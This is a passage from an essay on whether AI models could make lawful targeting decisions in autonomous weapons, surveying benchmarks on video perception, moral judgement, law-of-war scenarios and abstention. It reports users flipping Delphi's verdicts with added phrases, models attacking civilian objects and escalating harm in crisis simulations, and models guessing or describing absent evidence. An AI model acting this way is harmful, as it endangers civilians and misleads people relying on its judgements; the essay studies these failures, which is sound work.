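A man by the road raises his hands, and a soldier shouts. If the shout came first, the man is probably obeying it. If his hands went up first, he may already have been surrendering, or waving to someone behind the soldier.

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvOrderBench*, tested whether models can tell which of two actions happened first. They used 579 episodes from real videos of people handling objects. In one, somebody turns on a lamp and opens a notebook. The researchers gave a model four frames, which sometimes included the moments in the middle that settle the order. At other times the frames came only from near the beginning and end, so they showed that both actions happened but not which came first, and the correct answer was "unclear". The researchers also tried sets of six frames, to check whether a change in the answer came from adding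 the missing moments or merely from adding more frames.

GPT-6.1 Sol was right 97.3 per cent of the time and Gemini 4 Argon 94.1 per cent. The researchers did not test people in the same way, but two of them independently labelled 128 sets of frames and agreed on 97.7 per cent. The best models have little room left to improve on this test.

The best downloadable models did nearly as well when the frames settled the order. When the frames did not settle it, most of these models usually named an order anyway. Longer reasoning helped in these cases. Qwen3-VL-32B correctly answered "unclear" 33 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for the version that reasons before answering.

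The gap between people and models is larger on other video tests. ByteDance Seed reports that people score 95.2 per cent on TOMATO, an older test of motion and order, and that no model scores above 61 without extra tools. On *VGenST-Bench* (2026), which combines questions about space and time, Gemini 3 Flash scored 85.9 per cent and people scored 99. The best models can order two distinct household actions from a few clear frames, but that does not mean they can follow every movement.

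In EvOrderBench, the frames in the informative four-frame sets were typically about five seconds apart. A man can raise his hands in less than one second, so a weapon would need frames much closer together. It would also need a microphone, since frames carry no sound, and a shared clock for timing the pictures and sound. From 340 metres away, a shout reaches the microphone about a second after the camera records the person shouting. If the software does not correct for this delay, it may reverse the order of the shout and the raised hands.

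Faulty frame numbers could make a video model report events in the wrong order. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) found that Molmo2, a video model, infers the order of events mainly from the position numbers that software attaches to frames. When researchers reversed a video but kept each frame's original number, the model described the events as running forwards.

### Things that vanish

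Two men walk behind a wall with a long case, and one comes out with empty hands. Anyone watching would assume the other man and the case are still behind the wall. Even infants expect hidden things to keep existing. Psychologists test this by checking whether infants look longer at events that should be impossible.

Many tests of video models similarly calculate a surprise score for each frame from a model's output, as *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) explains. If the model has learned how objects behave, an impossible video should receive a higher score than a possible one. *IntPhys 2* (2025) does this with computer-generated scenes in which objects may vanish, change their properties, jump from place to place or pass through one another. People were nearly perfect at telling possible events from impossible ones, but most models scored about 50 per cent,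 the same as guessing.

Newer results also show a gap. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) reports that people detected 97 per cent of temporal faults, such as reversed motion. Models were weak on these, though good at detecting strange objects or layouts. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* has no category for impossible events, but it has questions about what caused something or what will happen next. GPT-6 Astra scored 58 per cent on those questions, and people scored 97. A model with this weakness might describe the man who came out from behind the wall quite accurately but leave the other man out of its count.

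### Adding detectors, depth sensors and trackers

In reply to much of this, engineers can rightly say that a weapon need not rely on one general model. A laser can measure distance directly. A detector built only to find people can count them, and a tracker can give each one a number and record who went behind the wall and who came out. The general model would then only have to interpret these results.

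Fu and colleagues found strong support for this in 2024. A specialist program for judging depth scored 97.6 per cent on their questions about which point is closer, against 59.7 for GPT-4V and 99.6 for people. Another specialist program matched the same point in two photographs 96.5 per cent of the time, against 33.7 for GPT-4V. The advantage was smaller where the task depended more on meaning. In finding the corresponding part on a different object, the specialist scored 71.2 per cent and people scored 94.6.

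*SpatialDuet* applies the same idea to two small language models, one better at measurements and the other at geometry. It sends each question to the model more likely to answer correctly. It scored 64.1 per cent on the test by Yang and colleagues, about seven points more than a single model of similar size.

An experiment in *ESI-Bench* (2026) shows more directly what better sensors would contribute. It gave Gemini exact three-dimensional data about a scene, more than any real depth sensor could provide. With the best choice of views, Gemini's score on questions about distance rose from 80 to 97 per cent, above the 79 per cent that people scored. On questions about spatial relations, however, its score fell from 47 to 42 per cent, while people scored 88. When Gemini chose its own views, exact data improved its score on relations, but only to 54 per cent, against 84 for people. These results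 are consistent with Sharkey's 2012 argument that adequate sensors would still leave a robot without common-sense reasoning about what they detected.

Tracking has so far helped only modestly. It raised Seed2.0 Pro's score on TOMATO from 59.9 to 65.3 per cent, about a seventh of the way to the human score. A system may also fail to use the tools it has. Vo and colleagues gave one model tools for cropping and enlarging pictures, but it used them on only 30 per cent of the questions and gained about two points. A weapon's designers could avoid that particular fault by making every tool run every time.

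Suppose perfect sensors detect a person about a metre tall crouching 60 centimetres from the road, with both hands moving at ground level and a thin object beside the left foot. They also show that two adults went behind the wall eleven minutes ago and have not come out. This information is far more precise than anything a general model could get from the picture alone, but it is equally consistent with a child planting beans and a child planting a bomb.

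The general model still has to determine which it is, and models usually do worst at this kind of judgement. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* covered four areas, and 21 of the 25 models were weakest on the questions about intentions, beliefs and social roles. On those questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 46 per cent and people scored 89.

Detectors also report only the kinds of object their designers chose in advance. One that finds people, vehicles and weapons will leave out the tray of seedlings, which may be the most important thing in view. To find the seedlings, the weapon has to rely on the general model's perception, which has all the weaknesses the detectors were meant to remove. If the detector reports a rifle where the general model reports a broom, someone must have decided beforehand which one the weapon should follow.

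## Moral judgement learned from text, from Delphi to law-of-war tests

Even if a model correctly reports that the boy at the roadside is burying something, the weapon's software still has to determine whether it would be wrong to fire at him. Researchers have tried to teach models this judgement from written examples, and have recently begun testing it on written accounts of battles. The best models now do fairly well, but only when they are given an account that someone else has written.

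### A model trained on people's verdicts

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) presented Delphi, a language model that takes a short description of a situation and returns a verdict such as "it's rude". They trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, their collection of 1.7 million judgements about everyday life.

The researchers assembled the Norm Bank from existing datasets. Many of the situations came from Reddit, including a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Paid online workers, mostly white, educated and American, supplied the judgements. They gave fewer than 1.7 million judgements, because software turned one judgement into several training examples. For instance, it made a second version of "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" with "rude" in place of "kind", which Delphi had to learn to reject.

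Delphi started as a general language model from Google with 11 billion adjustable numbers. Other researchers had trained that model further on common-sense questions, which helps because many moral verdicts depend on facts. Someone who doesn't know what electricity does can't see why it is wrong to ask a child to touch a live socket with a coin. Jiang and colleagues then trained the model on the Norm Bank for about three days.

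Nobody ever gave Delphi a list of principles, yet added details often changed its verdict in the right direction. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. Exploding a nuclear bomb to save a child was also wrong, so Delphi had not simply learned that saving children excuses everything. Speaking loudly in a library was rude, but it was understandable during an earthquake, and rude again if the speaker was shouting because he had lied about a fire. People who argue that nobody can codify morality say that no list of rules could capture exceptions like these.

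Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, tested this more systematically with 259 situations of varying complexity. When they added context to a simple situation, Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction as people's, and in 74.5 per cent of cases it also moved by the right amount.

On unseen examples from the Norm Bank, Delphi matched the workers' judgements 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3 and 79.5 per cent for GPT-4. Jiang and colleagues concluded that general training is not enough and that developers need to teach models morality explicitly.

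Their own figures make me-too explanations hard to rule out, however.

Delphi was trained on data from the same sources as the test, so part of its lead may come from reproducing how these particular workers grade. Trained on only 0.1 per cent of the examples, fewer than two thousand, it already reached 86.9 per cent. GPT-3 rose to 82.8 per cent when its prompt included a few worked examples, and the GPT-4 figure comes from a test without any. Much of the gap probably came from Delphi's greater familiarity with the test's conventions.

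### What a few extra words could do

The Allen Institute for AI put Delphi on a public website, where visitors soon found ways to reverse its verdicts. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Delphi condemned "drunk driving" but approved of "having a few beers while driving because it hurts no-one". Adding "if it makes everyone happy" made it approve of almost anything, including genocide. TechRadar's *AI chatbot justifies sacrificing colonists to create a biological weapon* reported similar results from adding that an act would create jobs or wealth.

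Delphi had learned, as the bear example shows, that a good purpose can excuse a bad act, but it could not reliably judge how good the purpose had to be. That would be a dangerous fault in a weapon, because nearly every attack has a stated purpose that sounds good, such as protecting a convoy. Proportionality requires weighing that purpose against the harm.

Delphi's verdicts also varied with the kind of person a statement was about. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi got 1.3 per cent of them wrong overall. The error rate was 6 per cent for statements about groups defined by wealth and class, and about 3 per cent for those defined by region of origin, such as people from the Middle East. The researchers note that people from regions in conflict were among those Delphi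 was most biased against, and these are the people an autonomous weapon is most likely to encounter.

Some of these errors came from the wording. When the statements said that people "should have" a right, the error rate fell to 0.2 per cent, perhaps because Delphi had treated some of the original statements as claims about how the world is.

The researchers tried two repairs. Extra training on workers' corrections to visitors' questions reduced errors on the original statements from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent. They also built a hybrid that checks Delphi's verdicts on a situation and its parts against ten written moral rules, such as "do not kill", and looks for the most consistent overall answer. The hybrid did 3.7 per cent better on visitors' trick questions, which posed extreme cases, but 2 per cent worse on ordinary ones.

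### Whether the average opinion is ethics

*On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) objects to the whole project of learning moral judgement from text. It compares the project with a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess came very close. Averaging works there because an ox has a weight that anyone can check. Averaging moral opinions gives only the usual view of the people asked, which can be terrible. Many people once defended slavery, and hostility to Roma people is still common in much of Europe. Societies change such views through argument and dissent, which are not possible with an average.

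They also reject the claim that Delphi, like a survey, merely describes what people think. When a model answers "it's wrong" about a new situation, that answer is a prescription, whatever the model's makers intended.

Jiang and colleagues reply that they built Delphi to predict judgements, that they do not necessarily endorse the judgements in the Norm Bank, and that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's decisions. They also appeal to the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed looking for patterns in many people's moral verdicts but later argued that principles of justice must sometimes correct those verdicts. Delphi supplies the verdicts, and the two repairs are first attempts to correct them. They also cite research that finds a good deal of moral agreement between societies.

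The point about agreement mostly doesn't answer the criticism, since people can agree on something and all be wrong. The appeal to Rawls is better, but it requires somebody to choose the principles, and the crowd's verdicts can't settle that choice. The distinction between predicting and prescribing also matters less for a weapon than for a website, because a weapon that fires whenever its software predicts that most people would approve is using the prediction as a rule.

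The criticism has less force against a model that applies the laws of war. States have negotiated and agreed on those laws, so a designer need not poll anyone about whether soldiers may attack a working hospital. But the treaties leave words like "excessive" to judgement, and the designer has to choose whose judgement to use. The Norm Bank's workers would be an odd choice because they judged situations such as quarrels between flatmates, not air strikes.

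### How general models compare with people

General language models now give moral verdicts, so developers no longer need a special model like Delphi to get them. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluated such models between 2020 and 2025. They found that the tests mainly checked whether a model's verdicts on carefully prepared scenarios matched people's.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, studied the steps before a moral verdict. They asked six models and some members of the public to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. Several hundred other people then compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one on each point.

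The first experiment used twelve published scenarios. No model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five points, and four of the six models did better at picking out the relevant features.

For the second experiment, the researchers prepared twelve unpublished scenarios that mixed relevant facts with irrelevant detail and avoided morally loaded words. Three of the six models now did significantly worse than the public at picking out the relevant facts. The other three did about as well as the public, as did professional philosophers.

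The differences were modest. The researchers scored each system and the public on a scale where the chance that assessors prefer one answer to another is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is the first answerer's score minus the second's. In the first experiment GPT-4o scored 0.33 above the public, which means assessors would prefer its answer about 58 per cent of the time. In the second, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.35 below the public, so they would prefer its answer about 41 per cent of the time.

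The public also had an advantage, because the researchers entered only the best of several human answers to each scenario. The assessors may have reacted partly to style, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025. Still, the same models took part in both experiments, so the reversal suggests that they did well on published scenarios partly because the people who wrote those scenarios had already decided what to mention.

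### Judging from a picture

Two other tests replace part of the written scenario with images. In NormLens, which Seungju Han and colleagues published in 2023, a picture can reverse the verdict on an action. Reading a book is normally fine, but not if the picture shows the reader driving. The test has about 10,000 human judgements on 2,000 action-picture pairs. The judgements of 2023 models often differed from these, and the models' explanations did not match people's well either.

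EgoNormia, by MohammadHossein Rezaei and colleagues (2025), uses 1,853 videos filmed from a participant's viewpoint. The model has to choose what that person should do next and the reason. The norms include safety, privacy, politeness and how close to stand to others. People scored 92 per cent, and the best model in the original study scored 45 per cent.

Vision-language models have improved since then, so the best models today would probably score above 45 per cent. The score also does not distinguish between misperceiving the scene and describing it correctly but choosing the wrong norm. Still, the 47-point gap is far larger than any Kilov and colleagues found with text, although the two studies measure different things. Neither the video test nor the picture test involves combat, where the people in view may be hiding what they are doing.

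### Scenarios from real wars

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945. The scenarios were drawn from historical databases and Red Cross legal cases, with the names of countries and places removed. Experts in military law then checked and annotated them. In each scenario, the model plays a commander and writes a plan of action.

The legal experts broke broad principles such as proportionality into checklists. Three language models then applied the checklists to each plan and decided by majority vote whether it complied with the law. The compliance score is the share of legal constraints that the plans met. A second score measures how many of the applicable constraints the model mentioned. Li and colleagues counted refusals to answer separately.

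| Model | Compliance | Constraints mentioned | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0 per cent | 90.4 per cent | 8.1 per cent |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5 per cent | 84.1 per cent | 18.4 per cent |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0 per cent | 82.5 per cent | 10.3 per cent |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2 per cent | 78.3 per cent | 4.4 per cent |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0 per cent | 75.4 per cent | 2.9 per cent |
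| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6 per cent | 70.1 per cent | 5.1 per cent |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5 per cent | 30.2 per cent | 0.7 per cent |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0 per cent | 28.7 per cent | 1.5 per cent |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0 per cent | 25.4 per cent | 1.5 per cent |

The last three are small models, with about three or four billion adjustable numbers each. Their answers often approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that these were protected. The largest models' violations were subtler, such as misjudging proportionality when a plan had several aims. Across all the models, disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of violations and attacks on protected sites 27 per cent.

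Li and colleagues argue that models break the law mostly because they fail to recognise that a constraint applies. Their evidence is that models that mentioned more constraints also complied more. But larger models do better at almost everything, so the two scores would probably rise together anyway. A second result supports the argument more directly. When five of the models reasoned at length before answering, their compliance rose by 3.8 points on average, and their written reasoning often included a check on whether the target was protected. However, Brophy (2025) points out in *Black Box Deployed* that a model's explanation may not reflect the process that produced its answer.

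The marking is accurate enough to distinguish a score of 92 per cent from one of 31, but probably not from one of 88. On a sample of 27 scenarios, the two best judges disagreed with the human experts about two, an error rate of 7 per cent, which is nearly as large as the violation rate they measured in Claude Opus 4.6. All three judges were among the nine models tested, so they also marked their own plans.

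A larger gap is that no officers took the test, so nobody knows whether a tired captain given the same briefing would score above or below 92 per cent. Arkin's and Heller's arguments depend on that comparison.

One published answer shows how a plan can respect the law in words only. DeepSeek-V3.2 was asked for a plan to reopen a road in front of a building that rebels hold next to a maternity hospital. The plan cites proportionality in forbidding tank fire at the building, since rubble could fall on the hospital. It then orders snipers to shoot at fuel cans on the rebels' vehicles. According to Li and colleagues, some of those vehicles would be in the courtyard beside the hospital, and the explosion would probably kill many of the people the plan was meant to protect.

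They also criticise the plan for telling soldiers to identify a hostile act before shooting at armed children, because the delay could get the soldiers killed. A reader concerned about child soldiers might consider that instruction a strength. Checklists reduce such disagreements, but someone still has to decide what goes on them.

### Simulated crises over many turns

A model's choices can change as a war goes on, which a single plan does not show. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 act for nations in 90 simulated crises across three regions. Each turn, the models chose from a catalogue of actions. Drinkall counted how often they chose civilian targets and targets with both civilian and military uses, and assigned simulated civilian casualties to the strikes.

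All three models attacked civilian objects, which breaks the rule of distinction. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 such attacks per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The models also accepted more harm as a crisis continued, with the average casualty value rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

These failures came from what the models were disposed to do, or from how they interpreted the simulation's instructions. They were not perceptual errors like mistaking a broom for a rifle, because the models chose from written actions and did not have to identify targets from camera images. A model may treat an imaginary war as a game and choose differently given evidence that the war is real, although nobody should rely on that.

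Drinkall describes the study as a proof of concept and does not claim that each decision had one right answer. The casualties are values in a scoring system, and the models were public versions, not adapted for military use and older than the best-scoring models in WARBENCH. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often a current model would choose a civilian target. They better support the conclusion that an army should test a model over a long sequence of decisions, because a test that stopped after the early turns would have missed most of the increase in harm.

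### The facts come with the question

All the tests in text share a limit that matters more than their marking. Here is the child by the road as a test writer might present him:

> A boy of about ten is crouching beside a road that army convoys use. He has dropped some coins and is picking them out of the dust. His sister is waiting for him. An armed drone is overhead. May it attack the boy?

Almost any current model would answer that it may not. Now suppose that the drone has a thermal camera that records a grid of 640 by 512 brightness values thirty times a second, or nearly ten million numbers every second. From high up, the part of one grid that contains the boy might be:

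```
112 113 112 114 113 112 113 112
113 115 121 139 136 118 113 113
112 118 158 187 179 141 114 112
113 124 171 192 188 163 117 113
114 126 168 181 184 170 122 114
113 119 147 160 166 151 128 113
112 114 118 123 121 119 115 112
113 112 113 113 114 113 112 113
```

The higher numbers are the warm patch. Software has to work out that the patch is a person, a child, and crouching. The coins are too small to appear. "Dropped" refers to an event that may have happened before the drone arrived, "picking them out" describes his intention, and "his sister" describes a family relationship. The test writer has supplied all of this in three short sentences. The writer has also left out the goats, the parked van and everything else in view, and has ended with a question that shows a legal decision is due.

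If the writer changes the second sentence to "He is covering a wire with dust", the right answer may change completely, even though the grid of numbers might hardly change. A model could therefore get both written versions right and still be unable to tell from the grid which one applies.

WARBENCH has the same limit despite its much longer scenarios. The briefing in the hospital example states that the building is a maternity hospital, that it shelters more than 800 people and that dust is hiding the red crosses on its roof. A pilot overhead would see only a dusty roof. The final question also prompts the model to consider child soldiers and proportionality. Claude Opus 4.6 therefore complies with 92 per cent of the constraints after reading a description that someone prepared with those constraints in mind.

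Li and colleagues made the briefings worse by deleting sentences at random. Claude Opus 4.6's score for decision quality fell from 0.84 to 0.74 with 40 per cent of the sentences gone, and to 0.52 with 60 per cent gone. Models tended to base their plans on whatever simple facts were left, such as troop numbers. But the score covers targets, forces, timing and the safety of the commander's own troops, not compliance with the law, and any human commander would also do worse with most of the briefing missing. The test also did not make models find facts for themselves, since the remaining sentences were still true and already put into words.

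An engineer could sensibly use one model to describe the scene and another to apply the law to that description, but the second model's performance would then depend on the first. Let *q* be the chance that the description gets the important facts right, *a* the chance of a lawful decision when it does, and *b* the chance of one when it does not. The overall chance of a lawful decision is *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*.

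Suppose *a* is 92 per cent, the description is right 70 per cent of the time, and half the decisions based on wrong descriptions happen to be lawful. The overall figure is then about 79 per cent. Perfect legal reasoning would raise it to 85 per cent, and perfect descriptions would raise it to 92 per cent. These inputs are invented. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* reports that the best model scored 46 per cent on pictured intentions and social roles, which suggests that 70 per cent may be too high for scenes that depend on what somebody intends.

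Presenting a dilemma as text can also change people's moral choices. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people resolved dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper. A fair test of a weapon would therefore give the soldiers and the software the same recording, and show the written account of what the boy was doing only to the person who marks the answers.

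## Whether a model can tell that it does not understand a scene

A weapon does not have to understand every scene if it can recognise the ones it does not understand and hold fire in them. This is probably the best hope for anyone who thinks progress in AI answers the objection, because it requires much less than dependable common sense. Such a weapon would not need to know whether the child by the road is playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, as long as it could detect that it can't tell. The legal rule about doubt has the same requirement.

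Researchers call it abstention when a model declines to answer or act because the evidence is too weak. Even a model that scores low on judging people's intentions from pictures would not harm civilians through such errors if it abstained on exactly the scenes it would otherwise misjudge. How close real models come to this depends on which scenes they abstain on as well as how many.

### Coverage, selective risk and calibration

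Coverage is the share of cases that a model answers, and selective risk is its error rate among those. Suppose a model would misjudge 100 of 1,000 scenes, and its software throws out the 300 judgements with the lowest confidence. If those 300 include 80 of the errors, 20 errors remain among 700 scenes, a selective risk of 2.9 per cent. If the model's confidence is unrelated to its errors, the 300 will include only about 30 of them, leaving 70 errors among 700 scenes, which is still 10 per cent. Coverage is 70 per cent in both cases, so a manufacturer who reports only that its weapon holds fire in 30 per cent of scenes has not told the buyer how safe it is.

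A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, when it states 90 per cent confidence, it is right in nine of every ten cases. Calibration is useful, but it is not enough to identify errors. A model that is right on 90 per cent of scenes would be perfectly calibrated if it stated 90 per cent confidence every time, but nobody could use that number to tell which scenes it got wrong.

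*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) measured these quantities for an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 300 multiple-choice questions about videos. The model gave a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer. With no threshold, 23.6 per cent of its answers were wrong. When Ortiz kept only answers with a confidence of at least 0.71, coverage fell to 63.7 per cent and selective risk to 9.4 per cent. The threshold removed about 52 of 70 errors, along with about 53 correct answers.

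So the model's confidence did help predict its mistakes, but an error rate of 9.4 per cent is far too high for a weapon. A stricter threshold left 52 answers with only one error among them, but that is too few answers to establish that the true error rate is low.

### Noticing that evidence is missing

The simplest tests use questions that have no right answer. In *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) made ordinary multiple-choice questions about pictures unanswerable by removing the correct option, replacing all the options with those from another question, or replacing the picture with an unrelated one. A model got credit only if it answered the original question correctly and declined to answer the altered one.

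LLaVA-1.5, a downloadable model, could answer about 70 per cent of the original questions, but it got credit for at most 7 per cent of the pairs, and for none when the picture was unrelated. GPT-4V, one of the strongest models at the time, got credit for 49 to 62 per cent of the pairs, although its accuracy on the original questions would have allowed 75 to 80 per cent. GPT-4V did worst when the correct option was missing. A weapon would face the same situation if its list of explanations left out the dropped coin.

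*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) comes closer to a weapon's situation. It contains 1,404 pairs of cases based on simulated physical events, such as balls falling through rows of pegs. In half of the pairs, one video shows how the event ends, while in the other a wall hides the crucial moment or the video stops before anyone could predict the outcome. The other half use the complete video in both cases, but pair it in one of them with a question that it cannot answer.

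When the prompt did not mention that they could abstain, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best of sixteen models, abstaining on 49 per cent of the unanswerable cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained on 30 per cent and GPT-5 Pro on 18 per cent. The models were about four times as likely to notice a flaw in the question as to notice missing evidence in the video. In a sample of answers that six models gave when they should have abstained, between 87 and 99 per cent described things that the video did not show.

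A weapon's designers would tell the model that it may abstain, so the results with that instruction are fairer. Given the instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained on 83 per cent of the unanswerable cases and wrongly abstained on only 4 per cent of the answerable ones. That is a large improvement over its results without the instruction, but the model still answered about one in six of the unanswerable cases.

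Pramono and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the internal numbers of a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to separate answerable from unanswerable videos. Given one of each, the classifier picked out the unanswerable video up to 91 per cent of the time, even when it had been trained on a different type of scene. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar gap in language models that reason at length, which answer problems even when their internal state indicates that no solution exists.

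Engineers could build such a classifier into a weapon's software to block an attack whatever the model's answer was. Other researchers are trying to close the gap in the model itself. *Dr. No* (2026) adjusts internal features to make vision-language models abstain when the evidence is poor, and *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) trains them to do so without a hint in the prompt.

A model's confidence can also stay high when it has less evidence. When Ortiz cut the number of frames from about eighteen to six, the model's median stated confidence stayed at 0.9. But the overall error rate rose only from 23.6 to 27.4 per cent, so there was little reason for confidence to fall, and selective risk at the 0.71 threshold stayed at about 9 per cent. Ortiz's conclusion that the model does not know when it does not know is therefore stronger than these figures support.

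More worryingly, when the model was given frames from only the first half of each video, its accuracy fell from 82.4 to 77.3 per cent, but the average probability it assigned to its chosen answer fell only from 87.1 to 86.1 per cent.

### Noticing that a clear picture has been misread

A program can check a picture for blur, darkness or a wall blocking the view, because these are properties of the picture. But a model may also mistake a woman's broom for a rifle in a sharp picture, and nothing about that picture marks it as one the model will misread. To hold fire in that case, the weapon needs some sign that its own reading is doubtful, and the fault that caused the mistake may also have produced high confidence in it.

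Miyai's spoiled questions and the hidden outcomes in TRAPSBench mostly measure whether a model detects missing or mismatched evidence. Ortiz's threshold experiment measures whether confidence falls when a model misreads ordinary videos, but it doesn't separate misreadings from other errors. In *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested missing and misleading evidence separately by moving a virtual camera around furnished rooms.

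One test removed evidence by placing one object in front of another so that less than 5 per cent of the second remained visible. GPT-5.4 correctly answered "cannot determine" to 21 per cent of the questions about the hidden object. Another test created misleading evidence by leaving two objects of the same type in plain view but moving the camera towards one of them, which made it look larger than it was. When asked how the real sizes compared, GPT-5.4 was right 16 per cent of the time, abstained 17 per cent of the time, and gave the answer the distorted view suggested 61 per cent of the time. It had been right 66 per cent of the time from the original camera position.

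Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 49 per cent of the questions about hidden objects but on only 5 per cent of those with misleading views. So an army that tested a weapon in fog and smoke and found that it held fire would have learned little about how the weapon behaves when the view is clear but the model misreads it.

A second viewpoint can expose some of these errors. Zhang and colleagues photographed 35 pairs of real objects from different positions, and GPT-5-mini gave contradictory answers about relative size for 30 of them. At least one answer in each contradiction must be wrong, so software can detect an error without being given the right answer. In another experiment, a better viewpoint raised the share of correct answers from 25 to 51 per cent. A depth map of the misleading view raised it only to 33 per cent, and made the model's answers match the distorted appearance more often.

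Models are poor at deciding when they need a second viewpoint. GPT-5.4 succeeded 71 per cent of the time when told to pick the most useful of five views, but only 28.5 per cent of the time when it first had to judge whether its current view was good enough. A drone could avoid that decision by always circling before an attack and holding fire if its two readings disagreed. This would catch the error if a broom looked like a rifle from one side only, but not if the model misread it from every side.

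In *SIEVES* (2026), the model zooms in on the part of the picture that supports its answer, and a separate step estimates confidence from that crop. If the model answers "rifle" but the crop shows bristles, the confidence estimate should be lower.

Training can also help a model with a known kind of trick. After extra training on hidden objects and misleading views, Qwen2.5-VL-7B almost stopped following distorted appearances. It hardly got better at judging size, and was right in 14 per cent of the misleading cases and abstained in the other 86 per cent. That result would be acceptable for a weapon. But the training covered the same kinds of difficulty as the test, and nobody can train a model to be cautious about a kind of misreading until someone has discovered it.

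### Whether training for reasoning makes models guess

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that models that reason at length noticed their own confusion less often than ordinary models when working with text. Their test has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as how much medicine to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram when the dog's weight is missing. Two reasoning models abstained 24 per cent less on average than the ordinary models they were built from, and often invented the missing information.

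Letting one of the models reason for longer made its answers more accurate but did not make it abstain more often, and sometimes made it abstain less. Its written reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the rewards used in training are the cause. If a correct answer earns a point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, guessing can't lower a model's reward.

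This does not seem to be true of reasoning in general. In TRAPSBench, reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash abstain more, by 4 to 13 points, but made a Qwen model abstain less. Reasoning made another Qwen model more cautious in the earlier test on the order of two actions. The models tested in AbstentionBench are also old by now. The effect probably depends on what developers reward, which they can change. A prompt that described when to abstain already helped both kinds of model.

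### How often the newest models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* covers much newer models. It tests them on factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. When a model does not answer correctly, it may give a wrong answer, a partial answer or none, and what the firm calls the hallucination rate is the share of these cases in which the answer is wrong. In late 2026 the lowest rate was 4 per cent, for Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. On the previous version of the test, the rate fell from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Differences this large suggest that guessing depends a good deal on how developers train a model and is not inherent in the technology.

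The rate is easy to confuse with selective risk. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, gives Claude 4.5 Haiku a rate of 26 per cent and GPT-5 a rate of 81 per cent, which makes Haiku look far safer. But Haiku answered only 16 per cent of the questions correctly, and GPT-5 answered 39 per cent. Leaving partial answers aside, this is what the figures imply:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk |
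|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 per cent | 22 per cent | 38 per cent | 58 per cent |
| GPT-5 | 39 per cent | 49 per cent | 88 per cent | 56 per cent |

Haiku gave fewer wrong answers because it answered less often, and that would matter a great deal if each wrong answer were an attack. But its answers were no more trustworthy than the other model's, because the two were wrong at about the same rate when they answered.

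AA-Omniscience is also a test of factual recall. A model that declines to guess the date of a court case has detected that it lacks a fact. Detecting that the object in a woman's hands may not be a rifle is a different task, so a rate of 4 per cent on AA-Omniscience is weak evidence of how well a model would do it.

### A guarantee and the assumption behind it

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can turn almost any model's confidence into a guarantee. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it in a system called KnowNo, which lets a robot ask a person when an instruction is unclear. For example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. A language model lists possible actions and gives a confidence in each. With a target of 85 per cent, the basic method works like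 this:

1. Engineers collect a calibration set, such as 400 situations for which they know the right action.
2. They record the confidence that the model gave to the right action in each situation, and find the level that 341 of the 400 reached. This is slightly more than 85 per cent, to allow for the size of the sample.
3. In a new situation, the software keeps every action whose confidence reaches that level.
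4. If exactly one action is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

The method guarantees that the right action will be among those kept at least 85 per cent of the time. This holds even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated, because a poor model leaves more actions on the list and the robot asks more often. In the kitchen, the robot asked for help in 67 per cent of trials and chose a right plan in 87 per cent, compared with 62 per cent when it never asked.

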